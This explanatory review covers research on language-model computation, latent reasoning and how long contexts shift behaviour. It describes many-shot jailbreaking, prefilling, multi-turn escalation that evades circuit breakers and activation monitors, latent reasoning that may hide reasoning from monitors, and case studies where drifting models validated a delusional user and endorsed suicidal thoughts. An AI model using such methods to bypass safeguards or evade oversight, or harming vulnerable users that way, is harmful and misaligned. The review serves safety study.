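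They used a Lag system, a kind of computer from the 1960s that consists of rules for rewriting a string of symbols. Suppose the string is ABDD and one rule is "AB gives C". The string begins with AB, so the system adds C to the end and deletes the first symbol, leaving BDDC. It then applies the rule for BD, and so on.

Schuurmans and colleagues converted a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They put the rules into a system prompt, turned off random sampling, and gave Gemini each pair of symbols that has a rule. It produced the right output for all 2,027. Since a Lag system only applies one rule after another, this proves that Gemini can run any program, given enough time and space for the string.

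The string stays outside the model. At each step, a simple program sends the model the system prompt and the string's first two symbols, then adds the model's output to the end of the string. An ordinary chatbot instead adds each token after the text it has read. The model receives only 2,027 different prompts, all of about the same length, however long the computation runs, so it passes through a small set of internal states. A model can therefore take part in computations of unlimited complexity without entering any new internal state, as long as something else stores the intermediate results.

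The method is far too slow to use. Moving the simulated machine one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps when the string has n symbols. A string of 100 symbols therefore requires 980,400 calls to the model for each such move.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules and repeated the proof with a Llama 4 model. They then did the same with untrained models, leaving their random parameters unchanged. They replaced the system prompt with two small networks, which they trained, one to translate the symbols into inputs for the model and one to translate its outputs back. Above a certain size, which depended on the architecture, the untrained models also followed all 1,857 rules.

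Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model "programmable", so that people can direct it in ordinary language, but does not give it its computational power. This conclusion needs qualifying for the untrained models, because a random network contains no information about the rules, so the two translating networks must have supplied it. The random network contributed a fixed way of mixing two symbols that was rich enough for the translating networks to use.

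### What the proofs do not show about trained models

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training finds them. Schuurmans and colleagues criticize earlier work on this point, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still call linking the formal results to real trained models a central challenge.

The universality proofs avoid this problem because they test actual models, but they use a prompt designed for the purpose, so they show almost nothing about how a model responds to ordinary requests. For example, Gemini could in principle run a program that prints instructions for making a weapon. It would only be processing pairs of code symbols, and no harmful request would appear in its context, so we would learn nothing about when it refuses such requests. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if a model fails at a computable task, one can in principle blame the prompt. This may be true,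 but users and attackers can't benefit from a prompt that nobody can find.

The proofs also require every step to be correct. If a model made an average of one random error per million steps, it would complete the 980,400 steps above without a mistake only 38% of the time. Real models can sometimes notice and correct errors, but their errors can also make further ones more likely, which a later section examines. In the proofs, a written token only stores a result, but in a trained model it may also change the model's tone, persona or willingness to comply.

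### Feeding back activations instead of tokens

Everything so far has assumed that the model's output passes through tokens. In latent reasoning, the model feeds an activation back into itself instead. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) sets out the difference. Here hₜ is the model's final activation at step t:

- ordinary generation: hₜ → token → embedding of the token → hₜ₊₁
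- latent reasoning: hₜ → hₜ₊₁

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. An activation of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, so in principle it can represent several lines of reasoning at once, whereas a token would commit the model to one.

The equivalence argument no longer applies, because hₜ will not in general equal the embedding of any token. Nobody can recreate the resulting states by pasting in text, so replaying a run requires recording the activations or running the latent steps again. However, this does not make every state reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity proof assumes that all the input vectors can be chosen freely, whereas here the model's own computation fixes them. Without randomness, each prompt still leads to a single trajectory.

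Methods differ in how far their inputs stray from those of ordinary text. Some feed in a blend of token embeddings, such as half "mat" and half "sofa". *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models can reason coherently with such blends. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds back the final activation directly. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) argues that this creates a mismatch, because the model learned to take embeddings as input and final activations lie in a different part of the space. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), the inputs that Coconut produced after training lay far from the embeddings of real tokens. But altering them had little effect on the model's answers, which suggests that the model was relying on shortcuts and not reasoning in these states.

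In theory, latent reasoning can save many steps. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that a large enough model can carry out all the independent parts of a calculation in the same latent step. It could combine 1,000 bookshelf instructions in pairs and need only about ten steps, while writing down the books' order after each instruction takes 1,000. Chain of thought has a different advantage, which is that it can sample tokens at random. This lets a model estimate the number of solutions to some problems for which an exact count is intractable, and Xu and Sato show that latent reasoning without randomness cannot always match this.

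They also analyse looped transformers, which pass the activations at every position through the same layers several times. A related technique may already be in wide use. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), called the technique "recurrent depth", a term that usually refers to looping.

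Looping and Coconut differ in whether text can reproduce the model's states. If a looped model still takes in only tokens, the loops are part of F in the recurrence, and pasting in the same tokens gives the same states. The model does more work between tokens, however, so its written reasoning may reveal less of what it computes. With Coconut, the model feeds activations back into its context in place of tokens, and no text can replace them.

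## Why do hundreds of examples overcome refusals that a few do not?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A model will usually still refuse if the prompt first shows a few examples of an assistant complying with such requests. In 2024, researchers found that hundreds of examples often got models to comply. This is one of the clearest cases of a longer context changing what a model does, although the researchers, not the model, supplied the text.

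### The 2024 experiments

During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra space for an invented conversation in which an assistant complied with one harmful request after another. The request they wanted the model to answer came last. A model without safety training wrote the examples, or "shots", each of which is a request and its answer.

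"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested three kinds of behaviour: helping with harmful tasks such as spreading disinformation, answering yes-or-no questions as someone with traits such as psychopathy would, and insulting users who asked harmless questions. Five examples did not work at all on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. For the harmful tasks, the share of harmful replies had still not levelled off when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. For the yes-or-no questions, about 128 examples were enough to produce the behaviour in all five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

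Examples on a variety of other subjects could make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but examples that all involved discrimination could not. The model was therefore learning something more general than how to answer questions on one subject, though it needed varied examples to do so.

The examples also changed the model's activations. In one test, Anil and colleagues replaced the usual "user" and "assistant" labels with different ones. As the examples accumulated, the activations at the new labels came to resemble those at the usual labels.

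Shorter prompts can also produce the behaviour. Anil and colleagues needed fewer shots when they added a short jailbreak of another kind to every example. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, starting the reply with the word "Here" made a small Llama model comply with almost every request.

### A power law

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to a harmful reply, which can reveal a change even when the model almost never gives that reply. On average, it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

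−log P(harmful reply) = C / nᵅ + K.

A model that is less likely to comply at the start has a higher C, and one that responds faster to additional examples has a higher α. If K is above zero, the probability of compliance cannot rise above e⁻ᴷ, however many examples there are.

In an invented case, the reply is one word, C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. At 4 shots, −log P is 4, which means a probability of 2%. The probability rises to 14% at 16 shots, 37% at 64 and 61% at 256. −log P halves every time the number of shots quadruples, so there is no threshold at which the examples start to work. The first few examples move the model towards compliance, but at a probability of 2%, a test with a few dozen replies could easily find no compliant ones.

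The same kind of formula fits tasks unrelated to safety, such as answering trivia or logic questions after seeing worked examples. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, calls the patterns "strikingly similar". Models generally get better at a task when they see examples of it, which researchers call in-context learning. If many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism, developers may find it hard to prevent without damaging this useful ability.

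However, similar curves do not prove that the mechanism is the same. Anil and colleagues showed that power laws can arise in a simplified model from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They did not test whether induction heads cause the effect in real models.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α, so they needed fewer examples. Safety training mainly raised C and left α about the same, even when the training data included many-shot attacks of up to ten shots. In the invented case, doubling C to 16 quadruples the number of shots needed to reach any given probability, so reaching 61% takes 1,024 shots instead of 256. The model would refuse more often on every short test, but a long enough prompt would still overcome its refusals.

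### Newer models

The models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models, three of them more recent, on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 examples before each request. Some examples showed an assistant complying with a harmful request, and others showed it answering a harmless one.

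| Model | Compliance with no examples | Effect of adding harmless examples to harmful ones | Effect of order (32 examples of each kind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | Less compliance | About 19 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | Less compliance | 35 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16% | No clear effect | About 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% | Slightly more compliance | At most 2 points |

In the first three models, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples. Gemma complied with 68% of the requests after 16 harmless examples followed by 48 harmful ones. Compliance hardly changed in GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist this attack. Many-shot jailbreaking therefore still works on some recent models, but a long context does not always make a model vulnerable to it.

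A long context can also strengthen refusals. Llama complied with 20% of the requests after seeing 16 harmful examples followed by 48 harmless ones, compared with 34% when it saw no examples. Dai and Patel's fitted formula for Gemma implies that adding 63 harmless examples cuts the odds of compliance by more than half. They think ordinary helpful answers cue these models to act as the harmless assistant they were trained to be.

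The last column of the table compares putting the harmful examples immediately before the request with putting them at the start. In the three susceptible models, they had more effect immediately before the request. Putting them in the middle had about as little effect as putting them at the start, so the effect depended on whether any harmful examples were close to the request.

The effect of harmless examples also depends on training. In a version of the language model OLMo that had only learned to imitate sample replies, harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next training stage, which teaches the model to favour better replies over worse ones.

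In another test, every answer in the examples began with "Answer:". Llama copied this opening in 87% of its refusals, so the examples influenced its replies even when they didn't overcome the refusal. Gemma almost never copied the opening when it refused.

### Why gradual change can look sudden

In Bigelow and colleagues' account, examples are evidence about which persona the model should adopt. The full version of their formula is

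log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γNᵖ.

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of any steering. Bigelow and colleagues fit a, b, γ and p to the data. If every example counted equally, p would be 1. They let later examples count for less, with p below 1, because earlier studies had found that predictions improve with context according to power laws.

In this invented example, b = −6, γ = 1 and p = ½, so the log odds are −6 + √N. A researcher can also apply steering that adds 2 to the log odds. The percentages are the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

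| Examples | Log odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

Each row adds 2 to the log odds, but the first step takes only 4 examples and the last takes 28. The probability rises by less than 2 percentage points in the first step and by 38 points between 16 and 36 examples, so the model seems to change suddenly in the middle, although the evidence builds up faster at the start. Steering moves the midpoint from 36 examples to 16.

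Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas. Three had harmful traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), one believed in moral nihilism and one thought that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model was given 1,000 statements and had to say whether it would make them. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by always agreeing. The researchers fitted the formula using some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. For Llama-3.1-8B, these predictions gave the correlation of 0.98 mentioned in the first section. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

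This is good evidence that examples and steering have additive effects on the log odds, but weaker evidence that the model does anything like Bayesian inference, because a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and its effect became irregular at high strengths. It had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini.

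Dai and Patel found that 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples had very different effects depending on which came last. The formula cannot account for this because a sum is the same in any order. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments could not reveal the effect because all their examples pointed to the same persona. A fuller account would have to give recent examples more weight.

The formula also differs from Anil and colleagues' power law, because with log odds of −6 + √N, −log P eventually falls faster than any power of N. The two may look alike over the range researchers have tested, but they would give different predictions for thousands of examples.

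### Is there a prompt for every unwanted behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had earlier used similar reasoning to argue that safety training cannot fully protect a model if it only makes a behaviour rare. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊.

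Here w is the weight of the badly behaved part before the model has read anything. Suppose the prompt consists of sentences that are typical of that part. Each sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, and so raises the log odds of the badly behaved part. Wolf and colleagues assume that it does so by more than some fixed amount β on average. After n sentences, the log odds are then at least about

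log(w / (1 − w)) + βn.

If w is one in a million, the log odds start at −13.8. With β = 0.5, it takes about 28 sentences to reach even odds. If training makes w a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, it takes about 55 sentences, only twice as many. As long as w is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost entirely like the bad part. Wolf and colleagues also prove, under a further assumption, that a user can do this over a conversation in which each turn has a limited number of words.

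Any model's output can be split into two parts like this. The strong assumption is that every new sentence adds at least β, however long the text already is. In Bigelow and colleagues' data, later examples added less than earlier ones. If the evidence grew as 0.5√n instead of 0.5n, the first case would take about 760 sentences rather than 28. If the evidence stopped growing, there might be no prompt that worked. GPT-OSS's results up to 128 examples are compatible with evidence that stops growing or grows very slowly.

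Wolf and colleagues built prompts using the method in their proof and found that these produced unwanted behaviour in models from the LLaMA family. This supports the theory for those models. However, the theorem only gives a sufficient prompt length, so a much shorter prompt of another kind might have the same effect.

### Do examples lead to the same states as steering?

Examples and steering can lead to the same behaviour, but the non-surjectivity theorem implies that they almost surely don't lead to exactly the same activations. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the activations are at least similar.

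They first steered Llama-3.2-1B away from refusal and collected its replies to harmful requests. Then, without steering, they put 1 to 64 of these request-reply pairs before a new harmful request. They added the model's steered reply to the new request after it, so that they could compare activations at the same words. For each word, they measured the distance between the activation with steering but no examples and the activation with examples but no steering.

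The model began to comply at 32 to 64 examples, but its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering achieve a similar result in different ways. The results were not always similar, however. In one case, the steered model wrote a program for hacking into a network, whereas after 64 examples the model described a program to promote a secure network.

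Total distance cannot settle whether the two methods share a mechanism. If u is the refusal direction, the distance between two activations satisfies

distance² = (difference along u)² + (distance in all other directions)².

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number is the activation's projection on the refusal direction. The ordinary activation is (10, 0), and steering moves it to (0, 0). After 64 examples, it is (2, 30). The examples remove 80% of the refusal projection, almost as much as steering does. But they also move the activation by 30 in the second dimension, so its distance from the steered activation grows from 10 to about 30.

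Real activations have thousands of other directions, and 64 examples give the model a lot of other information, such as the subjects and style of the earlier replies. We would therefore expect a large total distance whether or not the examples reduce the refusal projection. Measuring that projection as the number of examples grows would show whether they do. Repeating the test with 64 harmless examples would also help show how much of the distance comes from the longer context.

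The test does show that the overall state after many examples is not close to the steered state. Researchers who use steering to imitate a long context may therefore miss some of its other effects. Consistent with this, Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from contexts with several examples had less effect on behaviour than vectors from single questions, even when scaled to the same length. Perhaps more of their length lay in directions unrelated to the persona, but the researchers found the result counter-intuitive and left it unexplained.

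### Does length alone weaken refusals?

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, the context became longer as the number of examples grew, so either could have overcome the refusals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to about 131,000 (2¹⁷) tokens. Each prompt contained an instruction, then the text that filled the context, then one of 50 harmful requests.

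In one comparison, they filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The success of the attack depended more on the length of the context than on the number of examples. They then tried other kinds of text:

- Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models.
- Ordinary prose worked better than harmful examples in the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model.
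- Meaningless filler text in imitation Latin worked about as well as harmful examples or better in the Llama models.
- A single example repeated hundreds of times worked better than varied harmful examples in the Llama models, even if the repeated example was harmless.

Longer contexts did not steadily weaken refusals in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that length is the main factor. With questions and answers, attack success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, then rose again near the maximum length. With ordinary prose, the first peak came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The smallest Qwen model was vulnerable only near the maximum length. If length alone were the cause, different texts of the same length should have had more similar effects. Some of the smaller rises and falls may be due to chance, since a success rate of 30% on 50 requests has a standard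 error of about 6 percentage points.

A more serious problem with the design is that, in the experiments with harmless text, the instruction at the start told the model to play a malicious role. The results therefore show how different texts affect a model that has already received a harmful instruction. With an ordinary instruction and harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the context was near its maximum length. An experiment to isolate the effect of length would need to combine harmless text with an ordinary instruction.

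Dai and Patel got the opposite result in Llama-3.1-8B, where harmless examples made the model refuse more. The malicious instruction may also explain this difference, because Dai and Patel did not use one. Under such an instruction, examples of an assistant cooperating might make the model more likely to go along with its role.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the architecture, but their own test of Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training makes this less likely. Harmful examples worked better before training than after it, while harmless ones had little effect before training and worked better afterward. The architecture was the same in both versions, so training must have caused at least part of the vulnerability to harmless text.

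A long document's subject can also matter. *LongSafety* (2025) suggests that a document related to a harmful request may bring out relevant knowledge in the model, even if that knowledge is not in the document. It also suggests that a long text can distract a model from the harmfulness of an instruction at the beginning. Both explanations come from examining individual cases, and only the second is about length itself.

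### Long contexts can also make states more alike

In an attention head, softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so each added token takes some attention away from the others, as the prefixes in the second section do. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) call the result attention dispersion in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*.

The head gives each token a score z and an attention weight proportional to eᶻ. If one important token scores 5 points higher than every other token, its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large as each of theirs. With 100 other tokens, it gets 148/248, or 60%, of the attention. With 10,000 it gets 1.5%, and with 100,000 it gets 0.15%. The head could compensate only by raising the important token's score as the context grows, but the scores in a given model cannot grow without limit.

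Vasylenko and colleagues measure how evenly attention is spread using entropy, which reaches its maximum of log n when all n tokens get equal attention. They prove that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the entropy divided by log n approaches 1 as the context grows. Softmax causes this, rather than length itself. When they replaced softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, a model trained on sequences of 64 tokens still had 95% accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens.

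When attention spreads over many tokens, changing one token has less effect on the average, and different contexts can lead to nearly the same activation. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) call this representational collapse in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the model's information about word order fades with distance, the final activations of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow.

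The injectivity theorem implies that the two activations almost surely still differ in exact arithmetic, but rounding can erase the difference. For example, a head might spread its attention evenly over a row of ones with a single zero at the end. The average is 0.9 for ten digits and 0.999 for 1,000. In a common 16-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1, the same result as if every digit were a one.

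Barbero and colleagues found a similar failure in Gemini 1.5. They asked it for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the row alternated between ones and zeros, or when the prompt included a hint to check carefully. When asked to count long rows of ones, it often answered 100. Collapse is probably weaker in ordinary conversations, which are much more varied than these rows.

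Models also seem to learn to limit how much information mixes. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B directs almost 80% of its attention to a marker at the beginning. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the marker's value vector was very short, so attending to it added little to the residual stream. When they removed the marker, replacing "greatest" with "best" in a text caused changes that spread much further through Gemma's activations.

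Such a marker also reduces the influence of added text. In the second section's example, the old tokens had a total weight of 100, and a prefix with a total weight of 1,000 took 91% of the attention. Suppose the context also contains a marker with a weight of 400, which receives 80% of the attention before the prefix is added. The prefix then takes only 1,000/1,500, or 67%, though this is still much more than a short prefix would take.

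Representational collapse makes the states that certain long contexts produce more like one another, but no more like those that short contexts produce. The states after 50,000 and 50,001 tokens of the same filler may be almost identical and still be far from any state that a short prompt produces. For repeated text, collapse implies that each further copy should matter less, so the effect on refusals should level off. This does not explain why Kim and colleagues saw attacks become more successful again near 2¹⁷ tokens. That is about the longest context their models support, and the models may have had little training on texts that long.

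## How do a model's persona and values shift over a long conversation?

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Over a long conversation, a model can gradually move away from that character, even when nobody is trying to make it. Researchers call this persona drift. In the experiments so far, the subject of a conversation has affected drift more clearly than its length.

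### Measuring distance from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that shows how close a model is to its usual character. They studied the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With another model's help, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model they were studying answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. They discarded the answers in which the model did not play the role, out of 1,200 per role, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the rest. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 answers that the model gave in its usual character. The Assistant Axis is the average for the usual character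 minus the average for the roles that the model played fully. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in a similar way.

A high projection on this axis means the model's activations resemble those of its usual character. The axis is also close to the direction along which Lu and colleagues found that the roles varied most. That direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, with the usual assistant almost at the edge. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models.

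Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be the character in the prompt. For example, when Qwen was told that it was an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style whatever the question. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona.

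### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long, where a turn is one user message and one reply. They repeated this with three different models as the user.

All three tested models drifted steadily away from their usual character in therapy and philosophy conversations, but stayed close to it throughout coding and writing conversations. This pattern held with all three simulated users.

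The models that Lu and colleagues tested had no system prompt, so the character they drifted from was the one they learned in training. Declining attention to a system prompt therefore cannot explain the drift. Other researchers have used that explanation for a different finding, that models gradually stop playing a character described in a system prompt.

The researchers also grouped the user messages by meaning and looked at the projection of the reply that followed.

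| Messages followed by a high projection | Messages followed by a low projection |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Demands that the model reflect on how it works |
| Technical questions | Demands that it describe what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures from vulnerable users |

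The meaning of the latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection, but only 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on its previous position.

The analysis does not establish this explanation, which would mean that a long conversation matters mainly because it leads users to write messages they would not open with. The fifteenth message of a therapy conversation usually shows what the earlier ones were about, so it can predict the projection even if the earlier text is the cause. The 10% figure is weak evidence too, because the change also depends on the previous message, which the analysis left out. A direct test would be to send the fifteenth message on its own in a new conversation. If the projection were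 just as low, the first 14 turns would not be needed to lower it.

A low projection doesn't require a long conversation. The researchers located the far end of the axis using a system prompt and a single question. In one of their case studies, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of illegal stock tips, and the projection was low from the start. It returned to the normal range over the following turns, as the user asked for ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

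The three tested models are much smaller than the leading ones and did no hidden reasoning, and no real people took part. The results therefore show that drift can happen in ordinary-looking conversations, but not how often it happens in current products.

### Does drift lead to harmful answers?

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a low projection goes with harmful behaviour. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 roles and a harmless question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. With ten opening questions per role, this made about 1.2 million combinations.

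The lower the projection in the first turn, the more often the model gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther from that end, the rate depended on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character it has taken on. In its summary of the work, Anthropic argues that a model moving away from the assistant character also moves away from the safeguards that training attached to that character.

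In this experiment, a role prompt caused the low projection, not a long conversation. The evidence that gradual drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user told Qwen that it was becoming conscious. Qwen was cautious at first, but the projection fell as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama gradually took on the role of companion to a distressed user and finally endorsed what looked like suicidal thoughts.

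The researchers replayed these conversations with the same user messages but kept the projection from falling below a set level, a method called activation capping. The models then gave safer replies, which is good evidence that the position on the axis affects them. The result does not show that the length of the conversations caused the projection to fall, because the users also became more insistent as the conversations went on.

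### A direction for truth can reverse

A conversation can move a model's activations along the Assistant Axis, and it can also change how the model represents a particular statement. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the second effect, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

They collected yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. From these they trained a classifier that finds the direction that best separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It gives each answer a score φ, which is higher the more the activation looks like that of a correct answer. They summarized the scores in a margin:

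margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)].

The margin is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's, summed over all the questions. In an invented example with two questions, the correct answers score 3 and 1, and the incorrect ones both score −2, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Suppose that after a conversation, the correct answers score −1 and 0, and the incorrect ones 2 and 1. The margin is then −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means the model now represents the incorrect answers the way it used to represent correct ones.

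Lampinen and colleagues first tried a very simple context, in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model then gave two wrong answers. The margin became negative within three turns. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. These directions may have tracked which answer the model was expected to give rather than which was true or right. To find a better direction for factuality, they added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to identify the correct answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it.

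They then tested this direction on two longer conversations. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some religious traditions, and ended up calling itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, the margin became negative in both cases. On general questions, it stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

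| Subject of the questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on treating the model's denial that it has conscious experiences as factual, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra conversation avoids this problem, and the effect there was larger.

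Testing the model with ordinary science questions after the chakra conversation would have missed the change, because it answered them almost as accurately as before. A monitor that relied on the factuality direction would also have failed, because it would have labelled false claims about chakras as true. A steering vector that normally made the model answer "yes" more often made it answer "no" more often after the chakra conversation, although it worked as usual after the conversation about consciousness.

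The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models are generally better at using their context, which may make them more susceptible to this reversal. The experiments covered only a few conversations and did not show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers.

### Gradual escalation can keep a harmful reply in a "benign" region

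Some conversations lead a model step by step to a harmful reply that it would refuse to give if asked directly. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied activations during five such conversations in Llama-3-8B and in a version of it with an added defence called circuit breakers. Other researchers had trained this defence on single requests to disrupt harmful replies while the model is writing them.

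Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on single requests to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations. It classified more than 99% of new examples correctly. They then took the harmful reply at the end of each conversation and fed it to the model with different numbers of earlier turns before it. The more turns they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifier labelled as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn. The reply's wording was the same throughout, so the earlier text must have caused the difference.

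With the full conversation in context, the model's activations were closer to those of harmless replies than to those of harmful ones. In this respect, the long context kept the model in a familiar region, where it had not been trained to refuse. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could miss this.

The defence transferred poorly to escalating conversations. Its developers had reported that it cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%. In automated tests with escalating conversations, 54% of attempts succeeded, compared with 64% for the model without the defence. These figures are approximate because the automated scoring did not always match the researchers' own judgement. The classifier may also have picked up differences unrelated to harm between single requests and conversations.

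This effect may not require several turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single, shorter prompt could often replace the whole conversation.

### Does it matter whether the model wrote its side of the conversation?

The same tokens produce the same internal state in a model no matter who wrote them, so authorship can affect that state only through what models tend to write or through the label that marks messages as the assistant's.

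Lampinen and colleagues' experiments bear on the first possibility. Gemma did not write its side of either conversation. The consciousness conversation came from an earlier publication, and another model wrote the one about chakras. The researchers pasted them in as if Gemma had taken part, and the margin still reversed. They then repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The margin on consciousness questions reversed in much the same way.

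In this conversation, then, the effect did not require the model's own wording, and using that wording did not clearly change it. This single comparison cannot rule out smaller differences or differences on other subjects.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether it matters that earlier replies are labeled as the model's own. They put the entire earlier conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The share of tokens classified as harmful was nearly identical, and the model generally still gave the harmful reply, so the label made almost no difference in these conversations. This may not hold for all models, since Li and colleagues found that about half of the models they tested represent assistant messages distinctly.

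The content of the replies sometimes mattered. When Bullwinkel and colleagues prevented the model from attending to its earlier replies, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose in some conversations but hardly changed in others, where the user's messages alone were probably enough to produce the same result.

Fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma conversations in which the user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant wrote one. The margin hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma that became conscious, but still much less than after the conversation about consciousness. The assistant's words were labeled as such in both cases, so the label cannot explain the difference. However, the assistant spoke as itself in the conversation and described a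 character in the story.

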